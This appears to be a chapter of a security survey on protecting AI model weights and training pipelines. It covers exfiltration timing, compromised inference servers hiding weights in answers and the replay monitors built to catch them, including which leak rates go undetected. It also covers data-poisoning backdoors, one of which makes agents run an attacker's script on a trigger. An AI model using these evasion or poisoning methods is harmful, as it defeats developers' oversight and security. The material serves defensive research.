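Someone who wants a rival's model can also try to imitate it through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. Distillation requires no access to the original weights, but it still requires computing power and a model to train. The resulting model usually performs much worse than the original, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

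Extraction means working out a model's actual weights from its answers, and RAND lists it separately from distillation. Brown and colleagues cite researchers who recovered all the weights of a simple classifier through its public interface in 2016, and another team that recovered the exact final layer of a language model in 2024. Language models have dozens of layers, so this is still far from recovering a whole one.

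Monitoring for stolen files does little to stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers. A million answers of 500 tokens each take up about 2 gigabytes, 1/500 the size of a one-terabyte model, and the service is supposed to send them. Developers can limit the number of questions per account, check the identity of heavy users and withhold the probabilities behind each answer. An imitator with many accounts can still collect many answers, and a strict limit would also affect honest customers.

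### How long a theft takes

For a thief copying the actual weights over a network, the basic calculation is

time to steal = size of the file / usable outbound rate

Sending a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. An egress limit caps the outbound rate, so it extends the time to harm in the earlier inequality. Over 93 days, even defenders who review logs only monthly have about three chances to catch the theft.

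Those times assume that the thief can use the whole connection. If genuine answers take up nine-tenths of it, the theft would take about two and a half years over a 1-megabit-per-second connection.

The cap also has to be high enough to serve customers. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A connection of 1 megabit per second could serve about 360,000 such users if they spread their requests evenly. A service with 100 million users would need about 280 megabits per second, enough to transfer a terabyte out in eight hours.

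Pictures, voice and video need far more capacity. Brown and colleagues model a thief who has taken over an inference server and hides the weights in its replies to accounts the thief controls. The time in days is

*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts and *s* the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each (3.6 terabytes), up to 200,000 accounts and a share of up to 10%. At the upper limits, the formula gives these times:

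| What each account receives per day | Full-size model | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The lower rows are a good reason to keep the language model on a separate server from the software that produces speech and video. The server holding the language model's weights then only has to send text, so the developer can cap its connection at the rate text needs.

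If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs *T* days finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues assume *p* is 0.1%, which gives the thief of the compressed model in the first row an 83% chance. At 2% a day, the chance falls to about 2%. They call their assumption "highly situational", so the formula is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting the outcome of a real theft.

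### What compression costs the thief

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models must work as soon as a server loads them. A thief can compress a model much more, then recover the lost quality with some further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small Alibaba models, measuring quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

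The smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, scored 56.5% at its original 16 bits per weight. At 1.15 bits per weight it still scored 54.9% after repair, and at 0.58 bits it scored 48.4%. The repair used a billion tokens of text, a tiny fraction of the 7 trillion in the original training. The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. It fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits per weight and to 48.5% at 1.5 bits. It also got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress. (The study's table labels the strongest compression "low" and the weakest "high".)

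Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold, and the model did lose some performance, more clearly in predicting ordinary text than in its exam score. They also suggest that a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, could shrink 160-fold, but they based this only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test the compressed model's answers.

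Fourteenfold compression would cut the time needed to steal a one-terabyte file from 93 days to about a week. But this assumes that the file starts at 16 bits per weight. DeepSeek already stores most of V4-Pro's weights at four bits, so compressing them to 1.15 bits would only make the file about 3.5 times smaller, and the theft would still take nearly a month. Nobody can be sure that a leading model would still work as well after this compression as a 1.5-billion-weight model did.

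The study also tested three defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights is meant to keep pieces stolen on different days from fitting together. The rearrangement was largely reversible for single layers, but recovering a whole model was much harder. The most promising defence was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the developer made that copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second. It survived a short period of further training, but Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark can help trace a theft but not prevent it, and the Mistral copy that leaked in 2024 reportedly carried one.

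### The argument over rate limits

RAND's experts had a heated debate about capping the output of systems that hold weights. Some thought it would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would barely affect legitimate use. Others thought it wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

Supporters and sceptics of caps on outbound data may have been thinking of different systems. A cap interferes little with a server that sends text to a few hundred thousand people, and it can lengthen a theft from hours to months. The sceptics have a stronger case for a service with 100 million users, where the cap has to be so high that it barely slows a thief who can use the full rate. They are also right to raise research clusters, where staff legitimately move checkpoints many times larger than the finished model. Compression makes any cap less effective, but a week still gives defenders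 much more time to respond than ten minutes.

RAND includes output limits in its SL4 benchmark and wants them built into hardware, because an intruder who controls a server's software could switch off a limit that the software enforces. Output limits also don't stop a thief from walking out with a drive. For a large public service, they probably have to be combined with some check on what the permitted traffic contains.

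### Replaying the answers

Weights sent as plain numbers are fairly easy to spot, since a filter can look for long strings of digits or unnatural text. But a compromised server could hide data in the choice of words, a technique known as steganography, and the answers would still read normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking whether the model would have generated those words.

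A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines all of them. Suppose the model gives "mat" 60%, "rug" 30% and "floor" 10%, and the seed produces the random number 0.72. "Mat" covers 0 to 0.6 and "rug" covers 0.6 to 0.9, so the software picks "rug". A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should also pick "rug", so if the customer received "floor", something has gone wrong.

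The replay doesn't always match, even when the server is honest. Graphics processors round results and may add the same numbers in a different order when serving more users, which changes the last few digits. If the random number had been 0.5999, a tiny change in the probability of "mat" could have turned the answer into "rug". With an honest server, mismatches therefore happen mostly when two tokens are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points they recorded, all the answers that had been identical up to then continued with the same token. On their own machine, with Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 99.8%.

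The trusted server, or verifier, allows for this by estimating the probability that an honest server with the same seed would output each token. A token that lost a near-tie gets a high probability, and one that had no realistic chance gets a very low one. The verifier flags tokens whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the proposed system, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, and the verifier replays a random sample. Replaying an answer takes less hardware time than producing it, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. This uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. If 1% of answers carried stolen data, a sample of about 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Building a strong case would require sampling many more, because a single answer may contain very little evidence.

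### The most that can leak

Rinberg and colleagues describe the problem as a game. A program on the compromised server receives a random *n*-bit secret, which stands for the weights, and must write an answer that conveys it to an accomplice outside. A "warden" examines the answer and the seed, then decides whether to flag the answer. The attacker wins if the accomplice recovers the entire secret from an answer the warden did not flag.

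The limit comes from counting the answers that would pass. If the warden accepts only *A* different answers to a prompt, an answer can carry at most log₂ *A* bits, whatever code the attacker uses. The attacker's chance of winning can exceed that of a pure guess by at most

(*A* − 1) / 2^*n*

With 1,024 acceptable answers, one answer can carry at most 10 bits, and the chance of conveying a 20-bit secret is about one in a thousand. The same counting applies to single tokens, so a position can carry one bit if the warden accepts two tokens there and nothing if it accepts only one.

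The bound holds only if the verifier is honest, the log is complete and the choice of answers to replay is unpredictable. The attacker also mustn't be able to choose the seed or send signals another way, such as through the timing of replies. An intruder who has taken over the inference servers may well attack the verifier next, but the verifier is easier to protect because it doesn't have to be fast or serve the public, and it needs to send out very little data.

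Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each position in the answers, they counted the tokens the verifier would have accepted. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, text that passed the verifier could carry less than 0.5% as much data as unchecked text, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 times as long. If an unchecked token can carry about 16 bits, that leaves at most 0.08 bits per token, and a real attacker would probably achieve less.

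The paper says that for a one-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, the check extends the time needed to steal the model from about one day to more than 200. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without the check. The one-day figure is correct if the paper means gigabytes, which would match its assumption elsewhere of a terabyte of text a day.

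The false-alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as under 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000. The graphs measure it in percent, which supports the lower figure. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. At 1%, an honest 500-token answer would get five false flags on average. At one in 10,000, about one such answer in 20 would contain a false flag, which is still a lot for a service that sends millions of answers a day.

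Compressing the model 14-fold would also cut the time needed to steal it from 200 days to about two weeks. But the calculation assumes that every answer the service sends carries stolen data. If only 1% did, stealing the uncompressed model would take about 55 years.

The tests did not include speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of it could let more information through.

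### Adding up weak evidence

An attacker who steals weights slowly may leave too little evidence in any one answer to justify an alarm. Testing repeatedly as answers accumulate could catch the theft, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this with an e-process, a running score that behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or worse. The score starts at 1. Before each answer, the monitor places a bet that the answer will contain a suspicious mismatch, meaning one at a position where no near-tie would explain it. If honest answers contain such a mismatch with probability at most *q*, the monitor multiplies its score by

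1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the mismatch occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet.

With *q* = 5% and *λ* = 4, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 4.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the server is honest and 5% of its answers are suspicious, the average factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If a leak raises the share to 20%, a typical run of five answers has one suspicious answer and multiplies the score by 4.8 × 0.8⁴, or almost 2. The score would then pass 200 after about 40 answers.

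The reason for choosing 200 is Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939. For a score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and isn't expected to grow,

*P*(the score ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. If the chance were higher, he could plan to stop at $200 and would average more than the $1 he started with, which is impossible in fair games. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set *α* at 0.005, so the alarm sounds when the score reaches 1/0.005 = 200. The inequality limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in the future, so staff can check the score after every answer without increasing that risk.

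In the actual method, the monitor adjusts its bets based on earlier answers and stops betting when those answers look normal. It also averages seven scores, each with a different threshold for how far from a tie a mismatch must be. Counting mismatches alone would be almost useless, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one, depending on the model.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated the honest rates from 125 answers per model and used a cautious upper limit for each, which raises the false-alarm risk from 0.5% to 1%. With so few answers, the limits are loose, and by their formula even a type of mismatch that never occurred in the 125 answers gets an assumed rate of up to 5.6%. A developer with millions of answers to calibrate on could set much tighter limits and would probably detect leaks sooner.

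They tried the monitor on four open models with simulated leaks, using 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers in each setting. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every leak on every model, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It never raised a false alarm on honest answers. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked more slowly was much harder to catch:

| Model | Slowest leak (bits per token: share caught) | Middle | Fastest |
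|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The last two models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. Even without a leak, their answers contained three to four times as many mismatches per token, which makes a leak harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the design is the cause, but many of the largest open models use it, so the poor results are a concern.

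The fastest leak that went completely unnoticed carried 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, eight times as many as DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on. Leaking weights this way would be very slow, even if they were compressed, but the rate is high enough for small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 30 answers, so a developer who relies on encrypted backups needs to keep the key where the inference server can't read it.

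The method of Rinberg and colleagues did badly in the same tests. They hadn't specified how to combine flags over time, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. This rule raised alarms on 98% to 100% of honest sequences and missed every leak by an attacker without the seed. The false alarms aren't surprising, because each sequence had about 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, and even one false flag per 10,000 tokens would produce five to eleven per sequence. The result counts against raising an alarm over a single token, but the e-process depends on the same kind of replay.

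The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as during calibration, and if the server is honest while the developer collects the calibration answers. Customers' questions change, for example when a school term starts, and the developer would then have to recalibrate or risk more false alarms.

The experiments handled one request at a time. A busy service handles many at once, which is a common cause of mismatches even without a leak, so a slow leak would probably be harder to detect on a real service than in these tests. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored both papers, and the same people devised the defences and the simulated attacks. A test by an outside team on a working service would be better evidence.

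### Decoy model files

Replay only works on a model's answers. A decoy, or honeypot, may make it easier to catch an intruder who is still searching the network for the weights. RAND includes "effective honeypots" in the SL3 benchmark.

A decoy model file needs a plausible name, size and location, and could contain an old model of little value. If an intruder finds one real file and nine decoys and can't tell them apart, the first file they open has a 90% chance of being a decoy, which would trigger an alarm before any real weights have moved. An egress limit makes decoys more useful, because a thief could spend 93 days copying a one-terabyte decoy at 1 megabit per second. If the decoy carries a watermark and later turns up elsewhere, the developer also learns when it left and from which machine.

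Decoys have to be kept up to date, because a folder unchanged for a year doesn't look like the company's newest model. Decoys also don't help against an intruder on the inference server, which has the real weights in memory.

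## Detecting tampering with data, code and checkpoints

Unlike theft, tampering always changes something. To find the change, a developer needs something to compare the model with, and the right comparison depends on which of three claims it wants to check:

- The bytes are unchanged. The file is identical to the one that someone recorded earlier.
- The approved process produced them. The weights came from the data, code and settings that the developer approved, and the machines ran the code correctly.
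- The model behaves as intended, including on inputs that nobody has tested.

One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false:

| Case | Bytes unchanged? | Approved process? | Intended behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly signed model trained on poisoned data | Yes | Yes, if the developer approved the data without noticing the poison | No |
| Model from a run that a faulty chip corrupted | Yes, since the last save | No, although the records look normal | Unknown |
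| Model that an engineer changed with permission but bad intent | Yes, since the signing | On paper | No |

All three models would pass a hash check, which only detects changes made after someone recorded the hash. Whether a developer can detect tampering therefore depends on where in the pipeline it happens.

### Poisoned text

Training text is the easiest part of the pipeline to tamper with, because developers collect much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which made large models seem hard to poison. For a model like V4-Pro, that share would be 33 billion tokens.

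*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

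A hundred poisoned documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, gave a similar result. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

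The backdoor in this study was very simple. It made the model produce gibberish, which is more of a nuisance than a danger and could be measured as soon as the main training run ended. The study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The largest model in the study had less than a hundredth as many weights as V4-Pro.

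*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor on models that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents looked like manuals, forum answers and change notes. Each stated as fact a rule linking a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily come up in Anthropic's own work.

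The team then put the models through three stages of clean training. Afterwards, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing such a path. The rate was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of punctuation, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model.

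This attack needed far more than 250 documents. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly half a million documents, judging by document sizes in a smaller test. With the punctuation trigger, the model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts after training on 2,500 poisoned documents, and on 0.8% after training on about 50,000. More poison shouldn't make the attack less effective, so these figures, each from a single training run, are probably very noisy.

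In other experiments, clean training removed much of the effect of poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the poisoned model's rate fell to 54.0% and the clean model's to 51.3%. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

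*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that turns off a model's refusals. Poisoning 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse made the attack work on more than 90% of prompts containing the trigger. But later training on clean examples of preferred answers stopped the backdoor from working. Developers can't yet predict which kinds of poison will survive clean training. It may work best when it covers the behaviour that the poison changed, as it did here, but that wouldn't explain why the preference for Boeing faded.

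### From a web comment to the training set

An attacker also has to get the poison past the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on ordinary web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then simulated planted comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of them, and 5.5% of the pages concerned passed the filters used for Olmo's training data. The chance that a random page carries a comment into the training set is therefore

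0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents. An attacker who skipped pages without comment sections would need only about 6,300 comments, if every site accepted them. Graf and colleagues didn't post their comments on real sites, where spam filters would block some of them. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough. Planting half a million documents this way would take more than 12 million comments, which would be much easier to notice.

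Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to reveal so little poison. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and a reviewer inspects 10,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

The reviewer would have to inspect about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of encountering a poisoned one. At a minute each, that is about ten years' work for one person, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

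Software can screen every document, and its false alarms are less of a burden than an intrusion detector's because the developer can discard flagged documents without investigating them. Losing 0.1% of the good text does little harm. If an attack works with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, a filter that catches 60% of the 250 would stop it. But if the attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to catch 96%. Random tokens are easy to filter out, but Hu and colleagues' manuals and change notes are harder to catch because they look like normal technical writing.

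Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping all outside data in isolation until it passes both automatic screening and human review. Reviewing 100 million documents at a minute each would take more than 800 working years, so people could review only a small part of a full training set. Thiergart and colleagues also call reliable detection of such content an open research problem.

### Compromised software

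Training code depends on many packages written by other people, and a malicious package can run with the same access as the developer's own code. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, had its own package of the same name on a separate server, but the installer gave priority to PyPI. For several days, many people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version got the attacker's package, which collected information such as login keys and sent it out disguised as requests for internet addresses. Guo and Tomlinson cite this as an example of a supply-chain attack on AI software.

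In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package that connects programs to language models. They had apparently obtained the project's publishing credentials through a compromised security scanner that the project ran when building its software. The malicious versions searched for passwords and cloud keys. They were available for only a few hours, but many systems download new versions automatically.

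Both attacks stole secrets, and there is no public evidence that either altered a model. But a package that can read the keys on a training machine can often change the data or checkpoints there too.

### Sabotage from inside

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial models were unaffected.

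Anonymous posts claimed that the intern had hidden malicious code in checkpoint files and quietly changed colleagues' software, so that their experiments failed for no obvious reason. ByteDance hasn't confirmed those details. They are technically plausible, because some common checkpoint formats can contain code that runs when a machine loads the file. Failed experiments are also normal in AI research, so a team could spend weeks looking for an accidental bug.

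A hostile employee may not need to break any rules. An engineer who chooses the training data could add a poisoned dataset and give a plausible reason for it. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person check the permissions, version and approvals before a model is deployed. This should stop an unapproved model, but not a harmful change that has already been approved.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

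Integrity can fail without an attacker, as when a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson warn that many defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests.

The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. Training often uses a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale) and seven for the digits. A fault that flips the last digit bit of 0.01 changes the number by less than 1%, while one that flips the highest exponent bit changes it to about 3 × 10³⁶.

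Meta reported six incidents of silent data corruption during the 54-day Llama 3 training run (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026). Consistent with this, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions to such corruption. Google reported that it disrupted Gemini training every week or two. These counts include only detected corruption.

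Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits while training small models to see what such faults do. Every corrupted run ended with different weights from the clean run, but the model's performance usually stayed close to normal. The researchers injected faults much more often than faults occur in practice, so the study shows what can happen but not how often. The study also tested only intermittent faults, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes the cumulative effect of permanent chip faults on the finished model as largely unexplored.

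An attacker may also be able to cause such errors. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which an attack on graphics processors' memory made models much less accurate. The attack used a version of Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells.

### Hashing and signing files

Hashing is fast enough to do routinely. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes 500 seconds. Splitting the file into 64 shards and hashing them in parallel reduces this to about 8 seconds, if the storage can deliver 128 gigabytes per second. The developer hashes the list of 64 hashes and signs the result, so one short signature covers the whole model. If the file changes later, the developer can use the list to find which shard is different.

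At the same speed, 130 terabytes of training text takes about 17 minutes and a 26-terabyte checkpoint takes about 3.5 minutes. This is fast enough for a cluster that saves a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes. A cluster that saves a checkpoint every 1.5 minutes would need about 150 shards to keep up.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It lists the hash of every file in a model's folder and signs the list, so checking the signature reveals a replaced settings file even if the weights are unchanged. A developer can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a free service that ties a short-lived key to an identity such as an email address. Sigstore records each signature in a public log, where a developer can look for signatures that someone else made in its name.

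The machine should check a checkpoint's signature before loading the file, because malicious code in it could otherwise run before the check. A format that stores only numbers removes this danger.

Hashes can also protect datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers could buy expired domains on such a list and publish their own pages there. If the list includes a hash of each page, anyone who downloads the data can discard pages that have changed, but they will also lose pages that changed for innocent reasons.

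A valid signature is evidence that the bytes haven't changed since they were signed, but only weak evidence that the approved process produced them. In the SolarWinds hack, attackers inserted malicious code during the build, and the company then signed the compromised software.

### Records of how a model was made

A provenance record describes how a file came into existence. The main standard for software is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. The record identifies the source code, the system that built the program and the hash of the result, and it can also list the packages the build used. SLSA has three levels for the build process:

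- Level 1: A record exists, but whoever built the program could have written anything in it.
- Level 2: A hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- Level 3: The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach, so malicious code in a build can't forge the record.

A provenance check could have stopped the LiteLLM attack. The attackers reportedly uploaded at least one of the malicious versions directly to PyPI, with no matching release in the project's source repository. An installer that required a valid build record would have rejected it. SolarWinds was a harder case because the intruders tampered with the build system. The best defence there would have been to rebuild the program on an independent system and compare the results.

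For a model, the equivalent record would list the hashes of the data, the version of the code, the settings and the checkpoint each stage started from. A custody log adds who handled each file and when. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, an intruder who edits an old entry also has to rewrite every later one to hide the change. Comparing the log with a copy on a separate machine would reveal even that rewriting.

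Guo and Tomlinson want custody records to follow data from its arrival to its "ultimate influence on a model's weights". A log can show that a run read a certain document at step 40,000, but not how the document changed the weights. Still, if the developer later learns that a source was poisoned, it can use the step numbers to go back to the last checkpoint saved before the run read any of that source.

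Provenance records and custody logs are evidence that the approved process was followed, provided that the people who write them are honest and the machines that write them haven't been compromised. They would probably have helped ByteDance identify who changed the code, but they don't show whether an approved change was a good idea.

### Comparing machines with a known good image

A developer can also use measured boot and remote attestation to check training machines. In a cluster, these checks must also cover firmware, the built-in software of components such as processors, network cards and storage controllers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can remain after the operating system or even the disk is replaced.

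They single out the baseboard management controller, a small computer on each server's main board that lets administrators control the machine remotely. It runs independently of the operating system and can install firmware, so an intruder who takes it over could alter a server that otherwise looks clean. Thiergart and colleagues would go beyond checks at start-up by allowing the AI processors in the zone that holds the weights to run only code that the developer had tested and signed.

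A software image that matches the approved one is evidence that the approved software ran, but it doesn't show whether the data was altered or the chip calculated correctly.

### Replaying training steps

An auditor can test the training process more directly by repeating part of it. The auditor starts from a saved checkpoint, runs the next few hundred steps with the code and data listed in the records, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A mismatch could be due to an edited checkpoint, code or data missing from the records, or a chip error. This test can't reveal a poisoned document that is in the records, because the auditor's run trains on it too.

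A 60-day run with a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes has about 9,300 segments. Replaying 93 of them at random takes roughly 1% of the original run's computing and has a 1% chance of including any particular altered segment. If a faulty chip affects 1% of the segments, the same 93 have about a 61% chance of including at least one affected segment. Random replay is therefore much better at finding a recurring fault than at finding a single deliberate edit, unless the auditor has a reason to suspect a particular segment.

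The auditor also needs the checkpoints. Storing all of them would take about 240 petabytes and increase the risk of theft. The developer could keep fewer checkpoints, which would mean replaying longer segments, or secretly choose segments in advance and keep only the checkpoints for those.

As with replaying a model's answers, rounding can cause a mismatch even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Training clusters add results from many processors, and the order can vary from run to run. Each step also starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences can grow.

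In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured numerical nondeterminism by repeating clean training runs of two small models and comparing the loss, a score of how badly a model predicts its training text. For one model, the loss differed between runs by up to 0.0005 at the end of training, but by as much as 0.009 at individual steps. An auditor therefore has to accept small mismatches, and an attacker can hide a change within that tolerance.

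An exact replay is possible if the developer controls every source of variation. Altenbernd and colleagues fixed the random seeds and data order on a single graphics processor, and repeated fault-free runs gave identical weights. When replay is exact, the auditor can compare hashes and treat any difference as a failure. Exact replay is harder on thousands of processors, and forcing them to combine results in a fixed order can slow training.

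The auditor should use different chips for the replay, because a chip with a permanent fault might make the same mistake again. But a different model of chip may round differently, which would make a tolerance necessary again, so the best choice is probably a separate set of chips of the same model, in the same arrangement.

Developers can also replay small parts of a run during training. Altenbernd and colleagues recompute the latest step when an update to the weights looks harmful, which prevented faults from doing lasting damage in their tests. Xia and colleagues recompute the attention calculation, which determines how much each earlier word influences the model's output, at every step and compare short fingerprints of the two results. This and their other protections together added 1.65% to 6.76% to the training time. The comparison assumes that a fault won't affect both computations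 in the same way, so it could miss a permanent fault.

### Watching loss and gradients

The easiest check uses numbers that the training software already produces. The loss should fall fairly smoothly during training, and the gradient, which determines how each step adjusts the weights, should stay within a normal range. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the gradient calculation, the gradient's overall size sometimes jumped from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, which a simple alarm would catch.

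Smaller errors are harder to find. Altenbernd and colleagues saw brief rises in the loss that they couldn't distinguish from normal training. Xia and colleagues found that errors in the attention calculation barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in the model's predictions caused bigger jumps that mostly faded. An alarm on the loss would therefore tend to catch the less harmful errors and miss the worse ones, so Xia and colleagues recompute the attention step.

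Comparing machines with one another can reveal some errors that don't show up in the overall loss. Many clusters give several machines the same weights but different batches of text, so their internal signals should be similar. Xia and colleagues compare each machine with the median of the others and repeat the training step if one stands out. Comparing weights is less reliable because the machines average their gradients before each update. Altenbernd and colleagues note that this can spread one machine's error to all of them, leaving their weights identical but wrong.

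These signals help detect accidents and crude sabotage, but they would probably miss careful poisoning. For the largest model in the 2025 study, only about one training token in 600,000 was poisoned, too few to noticeably change the average loss.

### What testing can't rule out

Developers have to rely largely on testing the model itself for evidence that it behaves as intended. If a model answers 10,000 random prompts without misbehaving, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.03%. But this result provides almost no evidence about prompts with a backdoor trigger, which a random sample may never include.

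Ordinary testing would have given the developer no reason to look for a backdoor in the 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues poisoned. These models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean version. On prompts without the trigger, they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

Trying every trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and testing a million a second would take more than 60 years. Testers can try likely triggers, such as company names, dates and file paths. This might have found the path containing "anthropic", but it probably wouldn't find an arbitrary string of characters. Researchers have also developed methods that search for backdoors in a model's weights or internal activity. Some have found backdoors that other researchers planted, but these successes don't show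 that the methods would find a backdoor designed to evade them.

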